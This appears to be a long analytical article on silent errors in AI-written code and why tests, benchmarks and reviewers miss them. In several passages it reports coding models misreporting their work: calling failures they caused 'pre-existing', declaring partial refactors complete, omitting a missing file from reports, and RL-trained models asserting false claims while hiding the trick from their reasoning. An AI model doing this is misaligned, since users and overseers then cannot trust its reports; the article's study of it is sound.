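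The most useful reply about ordinary programming comes from a developer who uses Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Several times a week, the model breaks something and then labels the newly failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether the test had failed before. When it replaces one function with another, it moves some of the callers to the new version and marks the job as complete. The developer has never seen it finish when there were more than about 100 callers.

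Other replies suggest different causes. One commenter tests models on eight projects made entirely of trivial parts and finds that the models fail where the parts interact. That pattern fits local prediction at least as well as it fits bad incentives. Another commenter found that Claude misbehaves mostly after setbacks, and that presenting failing tests as useful diagnostic information helps. Such rewording can change which learned habits the model shows, though it doesn't change what training rewarded.

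One commenter describes the thread's only experiment, a word game built for reinforcement learning in which pairs of words had to occur together in a common phrase. The models learned to raise their scores by insisting that a phrase was very common, even when it wasn't, and they usually left this trick out of their written reasoning. Training can therefore produce empty assurances when a grader accepts them. The game does not show how much this happens in the training of commercial coding models.

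Another reply is that much work is hard to check at first but becomes easier to check later. A strategy memo, for example, is easier to judge after six months. The same is true of timing faults, so the argument also applies to code that looks easy to check. A lock that is too short for its job works until the customer list grows, and a timeout that is too short for the network works until two heartbeats in a row are lost. If a grader runs the program for a minute, the faulty and correct versions get the same score.

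Training incentives would be a poor explanation if a model made the same false claims just as often before reinforcement learning, or just as often on tasks that a grader can check fully. Greenblatt sees more of them on tasks that are hard to check, but those tasks also tend to be harder to do, so a lack of ability would produce a similar pattern.

### A missing file and a missing column

OpenAI has measured one of the habits that Greenblatt describes. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI also publishes a safety document, called a system card, with the models. Its summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's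 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes these obstacles as "known".

When a model doesn't report that something is missing, an error that would have been obvious can go unnoticed. Suppose an agent has to copy a service's timeouts from `limits.yaml`, and the file isn't there. If the agent reports this, somebody can supply the file. If it fills in ordinary values and reports that the settings are in place, the user has a file that loads without errors but may conflict with the rest of the system.

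The models left obstacles out of their reports even though they had information about them, so missing information does not explain the omissions. OpenAI's instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions, so the models can report obstacles. They may have learned a bad habit in training, or they may use the relevant knowledge only when asked, and the effect of the instructions is consistent with both. Mowshowitz's impression from use is that training is the likelier explanation and that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader rates highly.

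A small experiment from January 2026 shows a similar substitution in code. Jamie Twiss, who runs the analytics company Carrington Labs, describes it in the IEEE Spectrum article *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*. Twiss wrote a short Python program that reads a table and adds 1 to a column that does not exist:

```
df = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1
```

Twiss gave the resulting error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. Changing the code cannot supply the missing data, so a good answer would point to the column or help find out what happened to it.

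| Model | Result in ten trials |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Three explained that the column was probably missing, six added code to report the problem, one repeated the original program |
| GPT-4.1 | Nine listed the table's columns so that the user could check them |
| GPT-5 | All ten used the row number in place of the missing column |

GPT-5's version runs but produces wrong values. If `index_value` should have held a price index of 104.2, the first row gets 1 instead of 105.2. Twiss saw the same tendency from older to newer Claude models but gives no counts. He guesses that companies train models on whether users accept their code, and that inexperienced users accept anything that runs.

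The experiment covers one task and one prompt, and Twiss alone judged the answers. The prompt also asked for code only, which discouraged the most helpful reply, an explanation. GPT-5's reading is also defensible, because this Python library calls the row labels the index, and someone who writes `index_value` may well mean the row number. The ten identical answers could reflect training that rewards code that runs, or a reasonable guess about an unclear request. Repeating the test with a column called `customer_age` would help separate the two, because that name would not suggest a row number. Newer models have since replaced all three in the table, so the counts do not describe current models.

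### Knowledge that stays unused

A model may have learned a rule and still write code that breaks it. When asked for a configuration file, it produces text that resembles other configuration files, which rarely contain any discussion of whether their values agree. If it is then asked to find faults, it produces text that resembles a review, and can point out conflicting values that it wrote in its previous reply.

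In an example from Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, models had built a set of questions meant to take several steps to answer, but the questions contained the result of one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model presented a neat sample without mentioning any problem, but it identified the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, has a milder case, in which a model called 5.6 Ultra produced a good design for a difficult problem when the user asked it to look hard at the problem.

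The security tests by Vargas and colleagues support the same conclusion. General security advice was enough to make many more of GPT-5.4's files pass the Trivy scanner. Such advice contains few of the exact settings the scanner checks, so GPT-5.4 must have already learned many of them. Claude Opus 4's larger improvement is weaker evidence, because its request listed the settings.

Asking a model a direct question can also make it seem to have known more than it did, because "Do you notice any issues?" hints that there is one. Greenblatt reports that a model once kept asking where the supposed issue was when there was none. Mehta's agents, given an old bug report, usually edited code that was already correct. A model that finds fault with everything would seem to have known about every real fault. A fair test would therefore ask the same neutral question about a faulty file and a correct one,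 and count only answers that name the actual fault. If the model names that fault no more often for the faulty file than for the correct one, it didn't know about the fault.

A model's admission also doesn't show what led to the error. When questioned, Opus 4.5 agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop, but Greenblatt gives this only slightly more weight than another model's reading of the same transcript.

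### Which explanation fits which error?

| Error | Best fit | Why the case stays open |
|---|---|---|
| `break` becomes `continue` while code moves | Local prediction | Nobody reports whether the model would have noticed the change if asked |
| A clean-up job ignores Slack's rate limit | Missing information | Slack publishes its limits, so the model may have known this one |
| The SQLite rewrite reads the whole table | Unused knowledge | Tests that compare results and ignore speed would also reward it |
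| An error turns into a plausible value | Training incentives | Human code does the same, so the model may be copying it |
| A list of used codes covers one process only | Missing information | A careful author would ask how many processes there are |
| A finished report on unfinished work | Training incentives | The model may report the gap as soon as someone asks |

Conflicting timeouts are not in the table because the published cases fit all four explanations. In the best-documented case, BAML, it is not known whether a model chose the 30-second timeout.

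One experiment could separate three of the explanations. Researchers would ask a model for a timeout under four conditions: with no information about the heartbeat interval, with the interval in a file the model can open, with the interval in the request, and with the interval in the request plus an instruction to check that the two values agree. If the timeout stops conflicting with the interval once the interval is in the request, the model had lacked information. If conflicts are already rare when the interval is in a file, the model looks up the information it needs. If they disappear only with the instruction to check, the model had learned the rule but did not apply it unprompted. If they persist even then, that would point to local prediction or to a model that never learned the rule.

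To learn what role training plays, researchers have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, only the companies that train them can make this comparison.

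## Why do passing tests fail to reveal these errors?

A project's tests often fail to expose a model's silent errors before users do. The benchmarks that grade coding agents offer the best measurements of how often a wrong change passes the tests.

The best known of these is SWE-bench, which takes its bug reports from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a report and the code from before the developers fixed the bug, and has to write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a program then runs two sets of tests, neither of which the agent sees. One set fails on the old code and must pass after the change, to show that the bug is gone. The other passes on the old code and must still pass, to show that the change broke nothing else. Mehta used SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems, each checked by three software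 engineers.

### A fix that switches off the check

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a wrong change that satisfied both sets. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has an object for points in the plane and refuses to create one with an imaginary coordinate. It can also leave expressions unevaluated, and in that mode it refused even the point (1, 2). The function `im`, which returns the imaginary part of a number, gave an unfinished expression instead of 0, and Python treated that expression as true. In simplified form, these are the agent's fix and the developers' fix:

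```
# agent
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# developers
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The agent turned the check off whenever evaluation is off. The developers corrected the check itself.

| Point | Evaluation | Old code | Agent's fix | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
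| (1, 2) | On | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| (i, 1) | On | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| (1, 2) | Off | Refuses (the bug) | Accepts | Accepts |
| (i, 1) | Off | Refuses | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses |

The bug report is about the third row, so that row has a test that fails before the fix and must pass after it. Tests that must keep passing can cover the first two rows. The benchmark had no test for the fourth row, so the agent's fix counted as correct. But the fix replaced a visible error with a silent one, because an invalid point can now enter later calculations undetected.

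### Few inputs out of many

Somebody has to choose which cases to test, and those cases are usually a tiny sample of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

If a fault affects a share f of the inputs, and a tester picks n inputs at random, the chance that every test passes is

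(1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 20 tests on random inputs will all pass 98% of the time. It takes about 3,000 such tests to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Developers do better than random choice because they try zeros, empty lists and the case in the bug report. But a developer who forgot a case while writing the code is likely to forget it again while writing the tests.

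Even an error that would crash the program can go unnoticed if no test runs the line that contains it. In another SymPy fix that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent wrote a handler for the exception `SympifyError` without defining that name in the file, and no test ran the handler.

### Combinations that nobody runs

Five settings with three possible values each allow 3⁵ = 243 configurations, and a sixth would make it 729. If each test takes five minutes because a timeout has to expire, testing all 243 configurations would take about 20 hours, which is too long to do on every change.

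A smaller test plan starts from the default values and changes one setting at a time. It takes 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 tests, and every value appears in at least one of them. But a conflict requires two particular values at once. The five settings form 10 pairs with 9 combinations of values each, or 90 in total. The 11 tests cover only 50 of these because no test changes two settings from their defaults.

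Suppose two of the five settings are a heartbeat interval and a timeout. If the network can lose two heartbeats in a row and delivery times vary by 2 seconds, the timeout has to be longer than three intervals plus 2 seconds.

| Interval | Timeout must exceed | 20 s | 40 s | 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 17 s | Works | Works | Works |
| 10 s | 32 s | Fails | Works | Works |
| 30 s | 92 s | Fails | Fails | Works |

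If the defaults are 5 and 120 seconds, tests that change one setting at a time cover only the top row and the last column, where every combination works. The three faulty combinations never run. BAML's developers similarly tested request timeouts and streaming but never the two together.

In pairwise testing, eleven well-chosen tests can cover all 90 combinations. The method still misses faults that need three particular values at once, and it cannot expose faults that the test conditions never trigger. For example, a timeout that is too short causes no failure on a test network that never loses a heartbeat.

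### A clock that barely moves

Tests that wait for real timeouts are slow, and tests that use a real network sometimes fail although the code is right. Developers therefore replace the clock and the network with small stand-ins. This invented test does so for the payment service from the section on timeouts, where each attempt may take 10 seconds, the waits are 1 and 2 seconds, and the whole operation has a limit of 30:

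```
def test_third_attempt_succeeds():
    clock = FakeClock()
    service = FakeService([Timeout, Timeout, "paid"])
    result = pay(service, clock, total_limit=30)
    assert result == "paid"
```

The fake clock moves forward only when the program waits between attempts, and the fake service reports its two timeouts instantly. The third attempt therefore starts at second 3 and succeeds at once, so the test passes. With the real service, the third attempt would start at second 23, and an 8-second reply would come too late, so the customer would see a failed payment.

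In the fake payment service, an attempt that times out also has no effect, but a real service may already have taken the money. A fake service has only the behaviour its author knew about, so tests that use it cannot reveal the author's false beliefs about the real one.

Fake clocks are still useful. If this one moved forward 10 seconds at each timeout and 8 seconds for the reply, the test would fail within a few milliseconds, as it should. Simulation testing applies the same idea to a whole system.

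### The same misreading in the code and the test

Coding agents often write the tests for their own changes. Suppose a company asks for a function that finds accounts that have been inactive for a year, so that it can delete them. The company considers anyone who pays a subscription active, but the request doesn't mention this. The model writes:

```
def is_inactive(account, today):
    return (today - account.last_login).days > 365

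def test_is_inactive():
    account = Account(last_login=date(2025, 1, 1))
    assert is_inactive(account, date(2026, 6, 1))
```

Both functions treat "inactive" as "has not logged in", so the test passes, but a customer who pays every month and never logs in loses their account.

If one author writes the code and another writes the tests, and each independently misreads one request in ten, both will misread the same request only one time in a hundred. When one author writes both, a misreading usually affects both, so the rate stays close to one in ten. Asking the same model for new tests may not help much, since Mehta found that a model's repeated attempts at a task nearly always all passed or all failed.

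A different model may not provide an independent check either. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave six models the task of determining whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair. All six failed because they treated it as the more familiar problem of checking whether brackets balance. This was one task in a benchmark of 164, and the models are from 2025 or earlier, but it shows that models from different companies can share a misreading.

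*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition's coding benchmark automatically checks tests that an agent has written. The grading program runs the tests on the code as it was before the change, where they have to fail. This exposes a test that would pass whatever the code did, but not a misreading. The test of `is_inactive` satisfies the check because it fails on the old code, which has no such function, and passes on the new code.

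The developers of the 12 projects in SWE-bench wrote its tests, and the agents never see them, so wrong changes don't pass because an agent wrote the tests. A team that relies on an agent's own tests has that risk as well.

### How many passing changes are wrong?

Wang and colleagues measured this using 877 passing changes that three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) had produced on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's complete test suite. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited along with their own fix, so a change can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. The complete suites showed that 68 of the 877 changes (7.8%) were wrong. One change to the web framework Django stored session data in an older format that Django's own function for reading that format could not handle.

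To find errors that no existing test covers, they built a tool called PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which the agent's fix and the developers' fix behave differently. It works in four steps:

1. It finds functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the changed code, and keeps up to ten with the shortest path to it.
2. For each function, it gives GPT-4o-mini both fixes, the surrounding code and examples of how a test reaches the change. It asks for tests that pass with one fix and fail with the other, and requests ten answers.
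3. If the tests don't separate the fixes and some fail with both, the model gets up to two rounds to repair them.
4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each fix. It keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times with one fix and fails at least once with the other, which removes most tests whose results vary by chance.

For the SymPy fix, PatchDiff generated a test for the case in the fourth row of the table above, an imaginary coordinate with evaluation turned off. Across all 877 changes, it found a difference in behaviour for 260 (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 had passed the complete test suites.

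A difference isn't always an error, because the developers' fix may be only one of several good ones. So Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand.

| Verdict | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Certainly incorrect** | **22** | **28.6%** |
| Breaks something that used to work | 11 | 14.3% |
| Fixes only part of the problem | 6 | 7.8% |
| Adds an unrelated change in behaviour | 3 | 3.9% |
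| Contains a plain mistake | 2 | 2.6% |
| **Certainly correct** | **4** | **5.2%** |
| **Impossible to decide** | **51** | **66.2%** |

The undecided cases mostly come from vague bug reports. One report described a crash when saving a chart from the plotting library Matplotlib. A reloaded chart keeps the object it is drawn on with the developers' fix but loses it with the agent's. The report doesn't specify what should happen after reloading, so either behaviour could be right.

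The 28.6% applies only to the 260 changes that behaved differently, not to all 877 passing changes. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are certainly wrong. The complete test suites exposed another 23 that PatchDiff did not flag, which brings the total to 97, or about 11% of all passing changes. These errors inflate the agents' success rates by a little over six percentage points. If every undecided change were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. Errors that neither method found would raise both the 11% and the 31%.

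In 21 of the 77 sampled cases, the agent's change differed from the developers' fix because it added behaviour, and in only 4 because it left something out. Eight of the 22 incorrect changes went wrong because of such an addition. One repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates. These additions can easily pass the tests because developers rarely write tests for behaviour they didn't ask for.

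### Would a maintainer merge it?

People who know a project can also review changes that pass its tests. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which maintainers often would not have accepted changes that scored well on benchmarks. In the study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests from five models. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model wrote each one.

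Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

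The 24 points are much too high as an estimate of how often wrong behaviour gets past the tests, because many of these rejections had nothing to do with silent errors. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't do its job, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two concern what the code does. The mix of problems also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, problems shifted from failed tests towards poor quality alone, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality.

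The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after the first review. METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject a correct change. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems (about 82). Because OpenAI selected the problems based on o3's failures, this share doesn't apply to the other 362 in the benchmark.

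In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. For example, one task is to make the code checker Pylint use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the developers of SymPy had fixed three bugs in one pull request, and the problem description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

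A model can pass such tests if it has seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes. A pass that relies on knowledge of the project's history is weak evidence that the model would get a new problem right.

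OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). In some tasks, the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, which was the largest disagreement between the two groups.

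The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks.

Overly strict tests can favour the weaker program. Sharifloo and colleagues describe a task that involved going through the addresses in a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4 followed normal practice by leaving out two addresses reserved for special purposes, and failed the test. Llama 3.3, an older model, included every address and passed.

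### Grading against a maintainer's standards

FrontierCode is designed to reduce both kinds of misjudgment. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks for projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours on a task. According to Lu and colleagues, the developer who writes a task has to try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, which exposes tests that check too little. The developer also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, to expose tests that are too strict. If a correct solution differs only in the names it uses, a language model adapts the tests to it.

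Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blocking: a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. Some blocking criteria concern faults that no test of the code's current behaviour could find. One task asks for a function that prints all of a program's warnings. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is the same as if every line had used the function, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line will go to the new destination.

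Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on what it calls thoroughness. These criteria cover unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the code. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one function and a similar function has the same fault, the agent should fix both. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged. Cognition's audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged versions, and one audit found a security flaw, so a maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code is correct either.

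Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

That score differs from a merge rate because a change that fails any blocking criterion gets zero, while every other change gets a weighted share of the points. A model would score about 49% if it met the blocking criteria in 60% of its attempts and earned 82% of the points on those, or if it met them in 49% and earned every point. Claude Fable 5.2 must therefore have met all the blocking criteria in at least 49.1% of its attempts, and failed at least one in up to 50.9%. Those criteria also cover design and the size of a change, so the failures include code that does exactly what the user needs.

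## What do human reviewers and reviewing models catch?

A person or another model may review a change after it passes its tests and before a maintainer merges it. A reviewer can notice things that no test covers, such as that a customer who pays every month but never logs in is still active. But reviewers mostly judge what is on the screen, so they can miss the many silent errors that depend on something not shown there.

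### What a diff shows and hides

Reviewers usually read a diff, a list of the lines that a change removes and adds, with a few unchanged lines around them. This invented diff makes a program send fewer heartbeats:

```
  service: invoices
- heartbeat_interval_seconds: 10
+ heartbeat_interval_seconds: 30
  log_level: info
```

These four lines are correct on their own, but the program that receives the heartbeats has a 40-second timeout, set in another repository. With the new interval, the receiver treats a working program as dead after a single lost heartbeat.

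| What the diff hides | Example | Where a reviewer would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| A value in another file | The 40-second timeout | The settings of the receiving program |
| A changed word in moved code | `break` became `continue` at sketch.dev | The old and new blocks, side by side |
| How the program runs | Each of four processes keeps its own list of used discount codes | The deployment files |
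| A line that nobody wrote | A missing security control | The requirements, or similar code elsewhere |

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests from open-source projects and sorted them by the location of the evidence for the reviewers' comments. For 232 of them (66.3%), the changed lines were enough. For 75 (21.4%), a reviewer also had to understand unchanged code in the same file, and for 43 (12.3%), the problem involved other files that depend on the changed ones. These figures cover only problems reviewers raised. Reviewers mostly notice what the diff shows, so faults outside it probably make up a larger share of all faults.

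### Three planted bugs in a voting machine

Careful experts can miss a bug even when it is in the code they are reading. Ka-Ping Yee's dissertation, *Building Reliable Voting Machine Software*, describes a test from before models wrote code. Lemmer-Webber (2026) quotes the description at length in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*. Yee and David Wagner planted an "easy", a "medium" and a "hard" bug in Pvote, a program for voting machines. An insider could have used any of them to influence an election. Yee and Wagner told the reviewers to search lines 11 to 109 of one file, but didn't tell them how many bugs were there.

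| Reviewer | Easy bug | Medium bug | Hard bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Sandler | Found within about 70 minutes | Found within about 70 minutes | Missed |
| Ian Goldberg | Found within about 2 hours | Missed | Missed |
| Yoshi Kohno | Found after about 4 hours | Missed | Missed |
| Mark Miller | Found after about 4 hours | Missed | Missed |

The reviewers spent about 20 hours in total on 99 lines. The pull requests in Kumar's collection add 218 lines on average, which would take about 44 hours at the same pace. Adding reviewers helped only a little. All four found the easy bug, but nobody would have found the medium one without Sandler, who knew Python very well.

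Three bugs and four people are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Yee and Wagner chose how hard the bugs would be. But the test was easier than ordinary review in one way, because the reviewers knew roughly where to look. Lemmer-Webber recalls Miller saying that once someone had pointed out the bugs, all the reviewers agreed that the bugs were obvious and that they should have found them.

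The test supports the claim that finding subtle faults by reading takes far longer than most reviews last. Lemmer-Webber goes further and concludes that people have no hope of reviewing the volume of code that models produce. The test can't show whether a model's code is harder to review than a person's. To measure that, reviewers would have to look for the same faults in both kinds of code without knowing who wrote which.

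### Does anyone read the change?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked GitHub pull requests over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. The 61.4% figure that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite may therefore be out of date.

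A recorded review can still be shallow. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who started the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests is 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that the comparison between agent and human pull requests reverses depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more agent changes and commented less over time.

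Simon Willison's rule had been never to commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else. About a year later, in a passage that Lemmer-Webber quotes, he admitted that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production, because the agents have become more reliable. As a model gets better at routine tasks, its user has less reason to read each change, including the rare one that contains a silent error.

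### What practitioners believe

The July 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues is mainly a collection of opinions. They gathered 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance and date, and drew a random sample of 3,100. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, labelled the claims in each document, and the researchers assembled these claims by hand into a map of 67 supposed causes and effects.

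Several of the claims concern silent errors. Many practitioners believe that agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so reviewers start to skim. Others believe that polished code "can lower the reviewer's guard", in the words of one quoted document. Some complain that nobody can explain why a model wrote the code as it did, so the reviewer has to guess what the code was meant to do before judging whether it does that. Reviewers who distrust AI-written code report that they read it more closely and find more problems, but work more slowly.

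Sources disagree about how well automated review works. One document reports that the review tool CodeRabbit found about 82% of planted bugs, with a 15% false-positive rate. Another says that automated review catches style problems but misses faults that appear only under load.

This evidence does not measure how many faults anyone catches. The sample favours people who like to write about their work, and some of them work for companies that sell review tools. Agarwal and colleagues note that language models may have written some of the documents, and they present the map as a set of hypotheses to test.

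### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, one of four serious incidents that week. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, added in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

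Amazon disputes this account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also calls reports of new approval requirements false, and told Rogelberg (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

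The Financial Times had seen two versions of the document for the meeting and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes beforehand, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The claim that the rule exists therefore rests on the newspaper's reading of an internal note, which the company contradicts.

Neither side gives figures on whether senior sign-off reduces faults. The wiki incident suggests that sign-off can miss errors that come from an outdated page. The page isn't in the diff, so a senior engineer would catch the error only if they already knew the advice was out of date.

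### Asking a model to review its own code

Many teams have a model review code as well as write it. In March 2026, *The Bug That Shipped*, by a programmer who writes as KatanaLarp, tested how well this works for faults that appear only in production. It used five models, all set to reason at length: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Each wrote code for ten common tasks, and the experiment included more than 3,700 trials.

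KatanaLarp asked models to review code they had written earlier in the same session. For faults that depend on how the program runs in production, the models named the fault in 13% of reviews when the question was open, such as whether they had any concerns. They named it every time when asked what would happen in a particular situation.

#### Retries that stay in step

One task was a function that retries a failed request. The models wrote something like this (simplified):

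```
def call_with_retries(request):
    for wait in (1, 2, 4):
        try:
            return send(request)
        except ServiceDown:
            time.sleep(wait)
    return send(request)
```

The waits grow, as they should, but every client waits exactly as long as every other. If a service fails while 1,000 clients are using it, all of them retry after 1 second, again at 3 seconds and again at 7. A service that has just recovered then receives 1,000 requests at once and may fail again. Jitter spreads them out. If each client multiplies its wait by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, the peaks become much smaller:

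| Retry | Requests in the busiest tenth of a second, no jitter | With jitter, on average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100 |
| Second | 1,000 | 50 |
| Third | 1,000 | 25 |

These figures assume that all the clients fail at the same instant and that every retry fails immediately.

With fixed waits, clients retry together only if they failed together, which is enough to cause the problem when a busy service goes down. KatanaLarp's explanation, that fixed waits pull clients that failed seconds apart into the same rhythm, is wrong because two clients that fail 0.4 seconds apart always retry 0.4 seconds apart.

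In the open reviews, Codex-5.3 mentioned the missing jitter in 63% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4%. One review concluded that "the logic is sound". When KatanaLarp asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the function at once, every model described the failure and recommended jitter.

#### A scheduled task that runs twice

Another task was to write a scheduler, a program that runs jobs such as sending a daily summary or processing payments. The models added a lock without being told to, to stop two threads from changing the task list at once. Like the list of used discount codes, the lock works only inside one copy of the program, so if the service runs as two copies, each one sends the summary and processes the payments.

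In open reviews, the models found real problems, including clock drift, discarded errors and slow tasks that pile up, but all of them concerned a single running copy of the code. Four of the five models never mentioned that two copies could run the same task twice, and the fifth mentioned it in 8% of trials. When asked what happens if two copies run behind a load balancer, which distributes requests between them, all five explained that customers could pay twice.

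This fault is harder to see than missing jitter because the fix lies outside the function, for example in a separate scheduling service.

#### An export that fills the memory

The third task that KatanaLarp describes in detail was to export a table from the database PostgreSQL to a file. In outline, the code did this:

```
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders")
rows = cursor.fetchall()
writer.writerows(rows)
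```

The call to `fetchall` loads the whole table into memory before the program writes the first row. At 1 kilobyte per row, 10,000 orders take up 10 megabytes, and the export works. With 500 million orders, the export needs about 500 gigabytes, and the operating system stops the program.

Here a review praised the code for streaming rows one at a time, which the code doesn't do. When the question mentioned 500 million rows, the models calculated that the data would total 500 gigabytes, predicted the crash and recommended a server-side cursor, which makes the database send the rows in batches.

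#### What the 13% and the 100% measure

Much of the gap comes from how the questions are worded. "What happens if 1,000 clients hit this simultaneously?" directs the model to the situation that matters and hints that something goes wrong in it. KatanaLarp acknowledges that a pointed question should do better than an open one and is surprised only by the size of the difference. The result is good evidence that the models can identify these faults when asked pointed questions, but it doesn't show that they would find them in a project where nobody knew what to ask.

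The post also gives no false-alarm rate on sound code, so the 100% doesn't show how often a warning is right. Suppose a team asks the model the same question about 100 retry functions, 20 of which lack jitter, and it catches all 20. If it also flags half of the 80 sound functions, 40 of its 60 warnings are wrong. If it flags only 5% of the sound functions, 4 of its 24 warnings are wrong. To measure the false-alarm rate, KatanaLarp would have had to ask about functions that already had jitter.

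Not every omission in an open review is a mistake. As KatanaLarp points out, a retry function for a site with ten users doesn't need jitter. A review that listed every problem that might occur at some scale would be tiresome to read, and the models had no information about the number of clients, copies or rows.

KatanaLarp argues that an experienced human reviewer would ask about jitter unprompted, but the experiment included no human reviewers. Almost none of the production configurations that Mehan and Saluja examined used jitter, so many people must have written and approved retries without it.

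This suggests asking the model what breaks and specifying the scale and deployment. KatanaLarp objects that a developer who knows to ask about synchronised retries would have noticed the missing jitter anyway. A team can partly avoid this problem by having one experienced person write down the questions for everyone, though the experiment didn't test such a list. A useful follow-up would give the model a general description of the deployment (three copies, 1,000 clients, tables with up to 500 million rows) and ask for concerns without hinting at any.

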